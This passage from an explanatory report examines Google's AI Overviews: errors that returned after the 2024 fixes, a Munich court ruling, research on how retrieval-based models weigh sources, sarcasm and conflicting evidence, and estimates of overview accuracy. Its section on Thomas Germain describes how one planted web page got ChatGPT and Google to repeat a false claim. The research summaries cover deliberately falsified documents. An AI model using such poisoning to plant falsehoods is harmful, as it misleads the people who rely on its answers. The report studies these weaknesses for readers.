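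By the autumn, Reddit may have been more prominent than before the cut. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) cited data from Ahrefs, a search analytics company, showing Reddit in 5.5% of overviews, compared with about 4% in BrightEdge's chart before the collapse. Reddit had clearly recovered, but the increase is uncertain because the two companies track different queries. Google may have become better at telling a useful reply from a joke, or it may have decided that first-hand advice was worth the risk, and citation counts don't show which. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) gave the latest reading, from August 2026, when Reddit's citations in AI Overviews dipped by 11%, much less than the 86.4% drop that the tracking company Promptwatch provisionally measured in ChatGPT's search.

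## Did the errors come back after the fixes?

The best-known error came back within two weeks of Google's 30 May 2024 announcement, and reporters were still finding new errors two years later. Some of the new errors closely repeat the launch failures, and others have causes that the 2024 fixes did not address.

### Glue again, from better sources

In June 2024 Colin McMillen, whom Android Authority described as a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza". The overview recommended an eighth of a cup, the amount in the original Reddit joke. According to 9to5Google, the answer drew on news articles about Google's mistake rather than the joke itself. One was a Business Insider article by Katie Notopoulos, who had eaten glue pizza for a story.

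The Verge's *Google still recommends glue for your pizza* (2024) describes running the query from McMillen's screenshot, to check whether the screenshot was fake, and getting the same advice.

Google has not published what its system retrieved, but the public evidence shows what probably happened. Before May 2024, hardly anyone had written about how much glue to put on a pizza. Then the overview's advice became international news, and many articles repeated its suggestion of an eighth of a cup. Google added those articles to its Search index, where they filled what had been a data void. They came from established news organisations, which it is reasonable for a ranking system to favour.

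McMillen had asked for a quantity. In an article explaining that Google had wrongly told people to add an eighth of a cup of glue, the quantity is what matches that query, so a system that looks for the best-matching passage can easily pick up the number without the explanation. The model would then have had a number, a respectable source and a question worded as if glue belongs on pizza. It repeated the advice, now with a link to a news site instead of a forum. Reporters wrote about the new answer too, which added more pages about glue and pizza to the index.

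The Verge's writer remarked that every such report was "training the AI". That is true only in a loose sense, because nothing suggests that Google had retrained its model on the coverage. The system only needed the new articles to be in the index, where Google adds news quickly. A correction can therefore become a source for the same error soon after publication, much sooner than if the model had to be retrained first.

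In May the system had relied on a worthless source, but in June it gave the same answer by misinterpreting accurate journalism, which is closer to the error with the book chapter about Obama. Google's new limits on satire and user-generated content could not have helped, since a news report is neither. Blocking overviews for the original query about cheese didn't help either, because McMillen had worded his query differently.

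The Verge also got a featured snippet for the query, taken from one of The Verge's own articles, that suggested adding an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue to the sauce. Language models don't write featured snippets, so choosing a passage without its context was enough to cause this mistake.

In fairness to Google, by June many people who typed the query were probably looking for the news story, and "an eighth of a cup" is the correct answer to a question about the notorious recipe. A good overview would have said that the right amount is none and then mentioned the joke. 9to5Google accepted that such a rare query was likely to cause problems, but objected that the system still used information from pages that clearly presented it as wrong.

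The answer soon disappeared. A day after The Verge's test, 9to5Google could not get an overview for the query or similar ones, and concluded that Google had disabled them. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reported on 12 June that Fortune journalists had tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue without seeing an overview. Google did not confirm that it had blocked the query, but told Fortune it was still refining "when and how we show AI Overviews" and making technical updates to improve their quality. The articles that had supplied the answer stayed online.

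### The wrong year

Almost a year later, AI Overviews got the year wrong. Android Authority (2025) reported on 28 May that a Reddit user had asked Google whether it was 2025 and got the answer no. Mehta (2025) got the same answer the next morning and reported it for TechCrunch in *Google fixes bug that led AI Overviews to say it’s now 2024*. Particle.news' *Google Patches AI Overviews After Falsely Reporting Year as 2024* (2025) described a version of the answer that mentioned New Zealand and included a user's San Francisco zip code.

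This error has little in common with the glue and rocks errors. It involved no joke, and the question made sense, had no false premise, and could be answered from any computer's clock.

Google declined to explain the cause, according to Particle.news. The fault may have been in the language model. A model is trained on text collected up to a certain date and has no clock, so unless the current date is supplied, the model can only infer it from that text. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user posted a reply from the model that firmly gave the date as 3 April 2024 and suggested that the user's system clock might be wrong. Another user had seen it give the date as 24 May 2024. Both were using Gemini directly, so a bad search result is unlikely to explain their cases.

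Retrieval could still have contributed to the fault in Search. A page written on New Year's Eve might correctly explain that 2025 had begun in New Zealand but not yet in California. If the system fetched that page five months later and ignored its date, the model could produce an answer very like the one users saw. This is a guess based on one detail, and both causes may have acted together. Google's 2024 post did not mention accurate pages that had gone out of date.

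Mehta reported that Google fixed the bug late on Thursday 29 May. The company had told Android Authority that it was working on an update for "this type of issue", which suggests a broader fix than blocking one query. But TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the fix worked only some of the time. Its writer suspected that the fix was manual, because the new answer began "Yes, according to the provided information, the current year is 2025".

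The odd phrase "provided information" may mean that Google made a better fix than TechRadar assumed. Developers commonly give a language model the date by adding it to the text the model receives with each question. If Google had started doing this, the model's answers might well refer to "provided information" that the user had never seen, and the change would help with every question that depends on the date. Google did not say what it had done, so TechRadar's explanation could also be right.

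Particle.news also reported that Lily Ray, a search analyst, criticized Google for fixing glitches one at a time. Her criticism fairly describes what the public could see. A user posted a mistake, reporters repeated it, and the answer changed within a day or two. Google may have made broader repairs out of public view, but that is hard to believe when the company will not name a cause.

Google's replies were also similar. In 2024 it had said that it would use isolated errors to refine its systems. In 2025 it told Android Authority that it would "use examples like this to update our systems". Late that year AARP, an American organisation for older people, asked about mistakes that included a mix-up over a non-emergency phone number. Google answered that with billions of queries a day there were "bound to be some oddities", and that it used such examples to improve. This is a reasonable policy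 for any large system, but somebody has to notice each error first.

Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025) noted that Google no longer hid the disclaimer about possible mistakes in that overview. The disclaimer doesn't make the answer more accurate, though it may lead a few more readers to check it.

### A lie planted on purpose

Early in 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether he could deliberately put a false answer into AI search. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip. According to the tip, anyone could change the answers these tools gave other people by publishing an article on a personal website, and some people were already doing it.

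Germain wrote a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his own site, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain reports that ChatGPT and Google were soon telling people that he could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist on Earth. The whole thing took him 20 minutes. Sims adds in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Google repeated the claims the day after Germain published them.

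Gizmodo pointed out that this was easy because Google's search trends data showed no interest in the subject, so a single page could dominate it. The rock answer had depended on the same weakness. In terms of retrieval, this is the May 2024 failure again, almost two years after Google said it had improved its handling of such queries.

Germain's page was harder to recognise as false than The Onion's article, which was full of jokes. His subject was silly, but the page stated a falsehood plainly in an ordinary ranking, and it was on a real journalist's website. A limit on forum posts would not have applied to it either. As with The Onion's article, the best clue was that no independent page agreed.

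Roytburg had already compared the glue loop to "Google bombing", a prank from the 2000s. Pranksters linked to a chosen page from their own sites, using the same words for every link. With enough of these links, Google treated the page as a good match for those words. In 2005 a search for "miserable failure" led to George W. Bush's biography on the White House website. "Liar" and "poodle" led to the page of Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, and "dangerous cult" to the Church of Scientology. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop the practice.

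The comparison with Google bombs suits Germain's test better than the glue loop, where nobody was trying to fool anyone. But a Google bomb needed many links, which left a pattern an algorithm could detect, while Germain needed only one page. A Google bomb also changed only which page came first. Anyone who clicked the result for "miserable failure" found a normal biography and could see that somebody had played a trick. In Germain's test, users got the false claim itself as an answer, from a company they had reason to trust.

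His test was a single demonstration on a subject with no competing pages. It does not show whether one blog post could change an answer about the side effects of a common medicine, where far more pages would contradict it. The practical risk is greatest for subjects that have little coverage but matter to somebody, such as a local tradesman or a new product, because a seller can write the only page about them.

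### Liver tests

Google's 2024 fixes had included unspecified refinements for health searches. In January 2026 the Guardian found health overviews that it considered dangerous. Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, singled out false information about liver function tests, which experts called "alarming". According to Storyboard18, when people asked for the normal range of liver blood tests, the overview listed numbers without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could compare a result with those numbers and wrongly conclude that nothing was wrong.

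Google removed the overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo entered both queries the following Tuesday and saw no overview (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, 2026). But IBTimes UK reported that slightly reworded versions could still produce one (*Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, 2026). Android Authority also found that Google had withdrawn summaries only for specific phrases the investigation had flagged (*Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice*, 2026).

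Google's 2024 promise never committed it to showing fewer health overviews, so saying Google broke it would go too far. But the liver case shows that, whatever Google changed, it still allowed summaries on questions where a missing detail could harm a patient. A rule for all questions about test results would also have covered the reworded queries.

Like the appendicitis answer of May 2024, the overview left out something a patient needed to know, even if the numbers in its table of normal ranges were accurate for the laboratory that published them. Google's 2024 explanation did not address omissions, but its position had shifted slightly by 2026. IBTimes UK reported that Google would not comment on individual removals but said it acted when summaries lacked context or fell short of its policies. Missing context is much harder to detect automatically than an obscene word or a false date,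 because detecting it requires knowing what a careful doctor would have added. In this case, experts contacted by a newspaper supplied that knowledge (Edwards, 2026, *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws*).

### A court in Munich

A German case reported in June 2026 concerned two Munich publishers. When someone searched for the name of their business with the German word for a scam, a combination Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers, according to the judgment of the city's regional court (LG München I, 2026). On 28 May the court granted most of the interim injunction they sought, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts usually require a search engine to act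 only after someone reports an obvious violation on a page it links to. The Munich judges held Google directly liable because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They reasoned that Google controls the algorithms and could have compared the text with its sources. They rejected Google's argument that users could check the links, because an overview that always needed checking would lose much of its use. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, summarizes the reasoning as "authorship rather than retrieval".

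The decision is not final, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google said it would appeal. In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company said it designed overviews to "reflect" information already on the web. That defence is weak here, because the court found no linked page that connected the publishers with the other firms. A court in Hamburg had already issued an injunction against an overview in September 2025, over customer criticism for which Google could produce no sound source. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) explains that the Hamburg judges required Google to act once the business had shown that the claim was false, but did not make it liable for every error. In Munich, Google also argued that an injunction was unnecessary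 because the disputed text no longer appeared. A newer overview included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The judges accepted that the text had changed, but Google had given no binding undertaking, and they could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

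## Why would a model treat a retrieved joke as evidence?

The judges in Munich thought Google could have compared the overview with its sources, but that comparison can't catch a joke that a summary repeats faithfully. To catch one, a system has to judge whether the page itself is serious.

Researchers have studied how models treat retrieved pages as evidence by running experiments in which they choose the pages, so they know exactly what the model read. Nobody outside Google knows exactly what its system read when it made the launch errors. The experiments used other models in simplified set-ups, not the system Google was running in May 2024, so they can show that a kind of failure is likely but not that it produced a particular overview.

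The experiments cover four abilities a model needs to answer questions from web pages: judging whether a page is credible, recognising that a passage isn't meant literally, handling sources that disagree, and declining to answer when the pages don't contain the answer. A model can be good at one and bad at the others.

### Relevance and credibility

Three months before the launch, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested which pages sway a model when two pages contradict each other. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected real pages on both sides through Google's search interface. From each page they kept the passage that best matched the question. For LLaMA-2 Chat, one of five models tested, this gave 238 questions and 2,208 passages. In each trial, the model read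 one passage arguing yes and one arguing no, and had to answer using only those passages. Each pair was shown in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of its trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

Wan and colleagues then edited the passages and measured how the win rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" at the end, which should have no effect. Compared with this control, stylistic changes such as adding scientific references or making the text sound more objective mostly had no effect or lowered the win rate. Putting the user's question at the top, after the words "The following text is about the question", raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Among unedited passages, those that closely matched the question tended to have higher win rates in every model except GPT-4.

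This is probably the nearest experimental parallel to the glue tip, which came from a thread about the exact problem the user had typed. But the parallel is loose, because Wan and colleagues did not show the models a page's web address or date, so a model could not recognise a trustworthy publisher. Their questions also had serious arguments on both sides, and the models are now several generations old.

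Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added the missing information about the source. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. The tables described fictional people, buildings and products, so no model could have learned the right answer in training. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer, first with no sources named and then with, say, one table attributed to a government registry and the other to a social media user. The change in probability measures the effect of the label. For example, a hypothetical rise from 0.50 to 0.70 when the registry was named would be a preference of +0.20.

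The 13 models, all with openly available weights, behaved similarly. Eleven favoured both governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also tended to side with newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. So a visible label makes a difference, and an anonymous forum username would probably have counted against the glue comment if the model had seen it.

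But Schuster and colleagues could reverse this preference just by repeating the claim from the less credible source. Repetition may have contributed to the return of the glue answer in June 2024, when many news articles mentioned the same eighth of a cup of glue. Those articles came from newspapers and magazines, so the credibility of the sources would also have favored the answer.

The experiment cannot show whether following such labels makes answers more accurate, because in an invented world neither date of birth is true. It also left out company websites like the one that carried the rock article.

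A model's answers about which sources are credible don't reliably predict which ones it will follow. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a passage was, the ratings were only weakly related to which passages influenced the models' answers. Schuster and colleagues got more consistent results with direct questions, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the model named one kind of source as more credible and then followed the other.

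### Recognising a joke

*Emotional RAG LLMs* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2024) cites press reports about AI Overviews among its reasons for studying sarcasm. The researchers had language models sarcastically rewrite Wikipedia passages from a standard question set, with some rewrites keeping the facts and others changing them. Four models then answered the questions from ten passages each, and the table shows how often they were right.

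| Passages the model read | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B | Mistral-8B | Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6% | 50.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Sarcastic but correct | 45.4% | 48.9% | 46.3% | 47.0% |
| False sarcastic ones placed next to correct ones | 41.4% | 45.0% | 40.4% | 43.9% |
| False sarcastic ones added to the search collection | 41.6% | 46.2% | 41.3% | 44.4% |

Sarcasm alone barely changed average accuracy, which went from 47.3% to 46.9% when the facts stayed correct. Accuracy fell to about 43% when false sarcastic passages were included. Reichman and colleagues conclude that models struggle to treat sarcasm as a warning of misinformation. They may be right, but none of their four collections contains the same false facts in a neutral tone, so the drop could mean that false passages mislead models whatever their tone.

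Sarcasm is also a poor substitute for The Onion's satire, which reads like ordinary news. For *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, a similar Australian site. They asked models what real event or habit each article was mocking and how the joke worked. The models could search the web before answering. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

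Four small open models averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 for identifying the target of a joke, and about half of their answers got the lowest mark. Gupta and colleagues found that the models often restated invented characters and events as fact. AI Overviews did something very similar with the geologists of Berkeley. Two much newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 on 100 Betoota articles under the same conditions, and their explanations of the jokes got almost full marks.

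The marks are fairly rough. Three of the study's authors checked 50 answers from one small model, and their average mark for the target was 2.7, compared with Gemini's 2.0, so the small models may be somewhat better than they look. The gap between the small models and the OpenAI models is still too large to dismiss.

This is the best sign that newer models understand satire better, but it doesn't show how they would handle a search query. Asking a model to name the target of the satire gives it a large hint that the text is satirical, which a model summarising search results doesn't get. Google also has to write overviews for an enormous number of queries, so it has a reason to use a smaller and cheaper model than the best one available.

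*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, comes closer to the situation of a search engine. It asks the model a question that has a satirical answer, as if the question were serious. The model fails if it presents the joke as fact, and passes if it denies that the event happened, doesn't know of it, or repeats the joke but labels it as one. Adding a retrieved satirical page to the question would imitate the rock answer more closely, but none of the studies described here tried that with a 2026 model.

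### When sources disagree

A retrieved page can contradict what a model learned in training, as the glue tip presumably did. Wan and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that models largely accept the retrieved text in such cases. Engineers often want this, because retrieval is supposed to correct outdated knowledge, and a model that rejected every surprising page would be useless for news. But the model may also treat a page that recommends eating rocks as a correction. An instruction to stick to the search results makes this more likely, since it discourages the model from using the general knowledge that would expose the joke.

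Pages also contradict one another. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a Google Research study, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) assembled 458 queries with an average of about nine search results each. Specialists labelled the kind of disagreement, if any, among the results for each query. Some results were out of date, some expressed different opinions, and some gave different answers that could all be right. Only five queries involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues think this is because search engines rank misleading pages lower. But they had picked the queries for other kinds of conflict, so five in 458 is not an estimate for Google as a whole.

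Each kind of disagreement calls for a different answer. If a user asks when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, a good system should give 4 April 2017 and ignore the one source that says 30 May. One model gave both dates, and its answer was wrong even though every sentence cited a source that supported it.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in its "thinking" mode with ordinary instructions, the search results supported 96.2% of its factual sentences, but only 68.3% of its answers handled disagreement between the sources correctly. Where the sources held conflicting opinions, the figure was 36.2%. The model often gave only one side, or gave both but leaned heavily towards one.

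*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by planting false documents. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963, a professor of the same name in 1956, and a doctored document gives 1998. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer that the documents supported and none of the planted ones. On 500 such questions, with all the documents supplied at once, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B 20.6%.

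The strict marking explains part of these low scores, since an answer that leaves out the professor counts as a failure even if the model ignored the false date. In a separate test on 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept the correct documents the same and added up to three that promoted a false answer. Llama's accuracy fell by 46%. Each of the two correct answers had only one supporting document, so once all three were added, the false answer had three times as many as either correct one.

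### Declining to answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what models do when the retrieved text doesn't contain an answer. It defines text as sufficient if somebody could give a plausible answer from it. On 115 difficult examples that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro distinguished sufficient from insufficient text with 93% accuracy.

The same model was much worse at acting on the difference. On the roughly 52 examples with insufficient text, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer 40.4% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.5% and GPT-4o 15.4%. All three declined to answer at least half the time.

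Retrieval seemed to make models decline fewer questions. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents and only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o hardly changed. Much of this drop is appropriate, because the documents answered many of the questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text may make a model more confident, whether or not the text helps.

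Their definition of sufficiency deliberately allows a text to be sufficient but false, because a working system has no list of correct answers to check against. The satirical page about eating rocks would very likely count as sufficient, since it gives a clear amount when the question asks for one. But a contradictory set of documents counts as insufficient, so adding an honest page about the dangers of eating rocks could make this check stop an answer that it would have allowed when the joke was the only source.

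These models date from 2024, and later results are mixed. Schuster and colleagues let their models reply that the question had no answer. This was the sensible reply, since the two tables contradicted each other and the models had no other basis for choosing between them. Without source labels, Qwen2.5 32B assigned this reply an average probability of 59.4%, but all three sizes of OLMo-2 assigned it 1% or less, and the largest did no better than the smallest.

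### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these abilities interact, though real models don't calculate so neatly. Suppose somebody asks how often to iron a lawn, and the only matching page is a satirical article in which groundskeepers recommend doing it twice a week. The system scores each page from 0 to 1 on its relevance to the query and on the credibility of its source. The satirical page gets 0.9 for relevance and 0.2 for credibility.

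A system that scores pages only by relevance answers "twice a week". If it multiplies relevance by credibility, the page's score drops from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, but the answer stays the same because no other page competes with it. The lower score changes the result only if the system also has an abstention threshold. If it needs a score of at least 0.5 to write a summary, it shows ordinary links instead. The threshold would not work with relevance alone, since the page's 0.9 is above it.

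Then a university publishes a lawn care page with one line saying nobody should iron grass. The page scores 0.9 for credibility but only 0.6 for relevance, because most of it is about other things. Its combined score is 0.54.

| Rule | Satirical page only | University page added |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | "Twice a week" (0.90) | "Twice a week" (0.90 against 0.60) |
| Relevance × credibility | "Twice a week" (0.18) | "Never" (0.54 against 0.18) |
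| Relevance × credibility, threshold of 0.5 | No summary | "Never" (0.54) |

The combined rule does well here because the credibility estimate is good. If a lawnmower company had copied the article to its website without a label, the system might give that copy a credibility of 0.7. The copy would then score 0.63, above both the university's score and the threshold. Four copies of the original joke would also beat both, with a total of 0.72, if the system added up the scores of pages that agree.

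A threshold of 0.75 would stop both errors, but it would also withhold the university's correct answer. The example also assumes that the model reads the university's page correctly, whereas Google's system misread the news reports about glue.

### What the remedies gain and cost

The simplest remedy is to filter the sources. Wan and colleagues suggested limiting retrieval to trustworthy sites but did not test it, and none of these studies measured a filter that removes only satire. Wang and colleagues reported results for the most extreme filter, removing every document. On a set of questions with subtly falsified documents, GPT-4o-mini was right 31% of the time without the documents and 21% with them. On questions about people or things that share a name, removing the documents cut its score from 51.5% to 1%. A real filter's effect would fall somewhere between these extremes, depending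 on how many useful pages it removed along with the bad ones.

Adding credibility labels keeps the retrieved pages and lets the model weigh them. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, the labels shifted answers towards institutional sources, but repetition could undo this. The researchers then trained models to ignore repetition while preserving their original preferences between sources. The training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of those preferences. These figures measure how consistently a model follows labels, and a model that always followed them could still repeat a newspaper's mistake.

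To handle sarcasm, Reichman and colleagues told the models to pay attention to tone and marked the passages that a separate detector classified as sarcastic. When false sarcastic passages were placed next to correct ones, this raised Llama2-7B's score from 41.4% to 48.2%. They write that the instructions helped models of every size, but in their results the larger Llama2-70B fell from 45.0% to 42.7%. It also got worse on ordinary passages, from 50.9% to 47.6%. The two Mistral models gained less than a point on the false passages.

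They also rewrote the retrieved passages in a neutral tone. Combined with the instructions, this raised Llama2-70B's score from 48.9% to 52.3% when the sarcastic passages were factually correct, and from 45.0% to 47.2% when false ones appeared next to correct ones. The Mistral models gained little or lost slightly. *Reading with Intent* (2025), a follow-up, reports an average gain of 2.8% for correct sarcastic passages, enough to restore the models' performance without sarcasm.

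Rewriting a satirical page in neutral language looks risky because it removes the tone but keeps the claim, turning a joke into a plain false statement that is harder to recognise. The glue overview did much the same thing by accident.

Gupta and colleagues had some success getting small models to explain satire in steps, first what the article appears to say and then what its writer means. On The Onion, Llama-3.1-8B's explanations improved from 2.91 to 3.80 out of 5. Its score for identifying the real target rose only from 2.01 to 2.33, so it got better at describing jokes but not much better at connecting them to what they mock in the real world. The model that graded the answers may also have scored them higher because they were longer and more structured.

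In the study by Cattan and colleagues, asking a model to identify the kind of disagreement before answering raised the share of answers that handled the sources properly by an average of 9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode rose from 36.2% to 73.3% on conflicting opinions, but only from 74.2% to 75.8% on outdated and false information, the group closest to the launch errors. Where the sources agreed, its score fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, perhaps because looking for a conflict makes a model more likely to report one. The method also needs a second call to the model for every query.

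When Cattan and colleagues correctly labeled the type of disagreement for the models, performance improved by an average of 24 points. The models could evidently write a suitable answer when given the type, but the best of them identified it correctly only 65.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate for up to three rounds, with another copy summarizing each round. On the questions with falsified documents, this raised Llama 3.3's score from 27.3% to 43.1% and Qwen2.5's from 38.5% to 57.7%. On their own harder set, Llama gained less than two points. The method also takes much more computing. Five documents and three rounds require up to 18 calls to the model (15 for the copies and three for the summaries), while the ordinary method requires one. Debate would also have done little for the rock query, because almost no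 other page addressed it and few copies would have had material to counter the satirical article.

Joren and colleagues combined a rating of whether the retrieved text was sufficient with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and withheld the answers that looked least reliable. The share of correct answers among those that remained rose by 2–10%. Withholding every answer based on insufficient text would have removed many correct ones, because the leading models got 35–62% of those right, sometimes from training and sometimes by luck. A stricter threshold therefore removes good answers along with bad ones, and the right setting depends on the subject, so it makes sense to withhold more answers on medical questions than on film recommendations.

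Training a model to say "I don't know" made it give more wrong answers in one experiment. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in a fifth of them, choosing examples whose text was insufficient to answer the question. On one set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, the share the model declined to answer fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The training itself, rather than the changed answers, seems to have been at fault, since a version trained only on normal answers never declined. Results also varied widely between points in the training, so this one failure does not rule out the method.

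## How accurate and well supported are AI Overviews now?

In 2025 and 2026, several groups estimated how often AI Overviews go wrong by entering large sets of queries into Google, saving the overviews that came back, and checking them. Experiments in which researchers choose the pages can't show how often Google's own product makes errors. The groups measured different things, including whether an overview's statements were true, whether the linked pages supported them, and whether those pages were trustworthy, but news reports often conflated the results.

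At launch, the overview about eating rocks accurately summarized an unreliable source, and the one about Obama made a false claim while linking to a reliable source. Overviews also often give a correct answer but link to a page that doesn't support it.

### Correct answers to difficult questions

The best-known accuracy figures come from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested overviews at the request of The New York Times. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Overviews gave the right answer 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, so the share of wrong answers fell by two-fifths.

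The queries came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built for testing language models. Oumi's software typed each one into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and converted it to text. GPT-5 then compared the text with the answer key. It checked only the answer to the question, so an overview that gave the right answer and then added a false detail still counted as correct.

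Some of the mistakes resemble those of 2024. One overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, when the correct year was 1986. It linked to a Facebook page that gave no date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Another overview linked to the right page but gave the wrong answer. It stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although the hall's site, which it linked to, lists him. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar error, in which an overview took the name of the wrong river near Goldsboro, North Carolina, from a tourism site.

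Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people actually search for. Google prefers its own corrected version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That is still a large difference relative to the error rate, since it equals about a third of the 9% of answers that were wrong.

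The complaint about unrealistic questions is also fair, though it is hard to say whether they make AI Overviews look more or less accurate than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI kept questions that at least one AI model had failed, according to The Decoder, so they are harder than most of what people ask Google. But OpenAI meant them for models without internet access, and they are easier for a system that can look things up.

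Oumi's procedure may also have made overviews look worse. When a search produced no overview, its software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. Google withholds some overviews that miss its quality threshold, so repeated attempts probably collected more borderline answers than a person searching once would see. Oumi also analysed only overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages that it could find on the page, and did not report in its post how many remained. The same post advertises Oumi's software for detecting hallucinations, so both sides of this argument have an interest in the result.

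### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The most repeated claim from the Times article was that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If one in ten produces a wrong answer, that is 57 million wrong answers an hour. At the measured error rate of 9%, it is 51 million.

This assumes that every search produces an overview, which is untrue. The number of wrong overviews is the number of searches times the share that produce an overview times the share of overviews that are wrong. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that half of searches produce an overview and estimated 616.4 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour.

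Estimates of how often Google searches return an AI Overview vary widely, and nobody outside Google knows the true share. Xu and colleagues got overviews for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in the spring of 2026. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports overviews for 51.5% of 5,000 queries that real people had typed into a search engine, tested in December 2025, but for only 8.1% of trending queries. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that the American share rose from 42% to 67% between 2024 and 2025 for the same 12,000 queries.

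These results differ partly because the studies used different kinds of queries. Trending queries are often the names of teams and celebrities in the news, and 51% of those that Xu and colleagues collected were about sport. Two-word queries, the most common length in their data, produced an overview only 3.4% of the time. A sample like that will give a lower figure than one with many full questions. Pew's figure of 18% comes from recorded browsing, so it doesn't depend on researchers' choice of queries, but it dates from March 2025 and the feature has spread since.

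The table applies several of these shares to 571 million searches an hour. The last column uses a hypothetical error rate of 2%, in case ordinary searches are much easier than SimpleQA's questions.

| Share of searches with an overview | Overviews an hour | Wrong, at 9% | Wrong, at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (assumed in the headline figure) | 571 million | 51 million | 11 million |
| 67% (test queries, United States, 2025) | 382 million | 34 million | 7.6 million |
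| 51.5% (real users' queries, December 2025) | 294 million | 26 million | 5.9 million |
| 18% (Americans' recorded searches, March 2025) | 103 million | 9.2 million | 2.1 million |
| 13.7% (trending queries, spring 2026) | 78 million | 7.0 million | 1.6 million |

The figure of "millions an hour" holds under all of these assumptions, but "tens of millions" holds under only some. Even the lower estimates apply an error rate from one set of test questions to all Google searches, a large share of which are attempts to reach a particular website. They also count a wrong year for a museum opening the same as a wrong dose of medicine. On the other hand, they allow only one error per overview, because GPT-5 had marked only the claim that answered the question. The overviews collected by Xu and colleagues contained about 13 separate claims on average.

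### Babies, pregnancy and physicians' standards

A single error rate is a poor measure of health answers, because a correct answer can still leave out what a patient most needs to know. Hu and colleagues entered 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy into Google in April 2025 and got overviews for 84% of them. In 322 cases Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet, and annotators found that the two were inconsistent with each other in 32.3% of these. When the annotators read only the text Google had highlighted, as a hurried parent might, the share rose to 40.7%.

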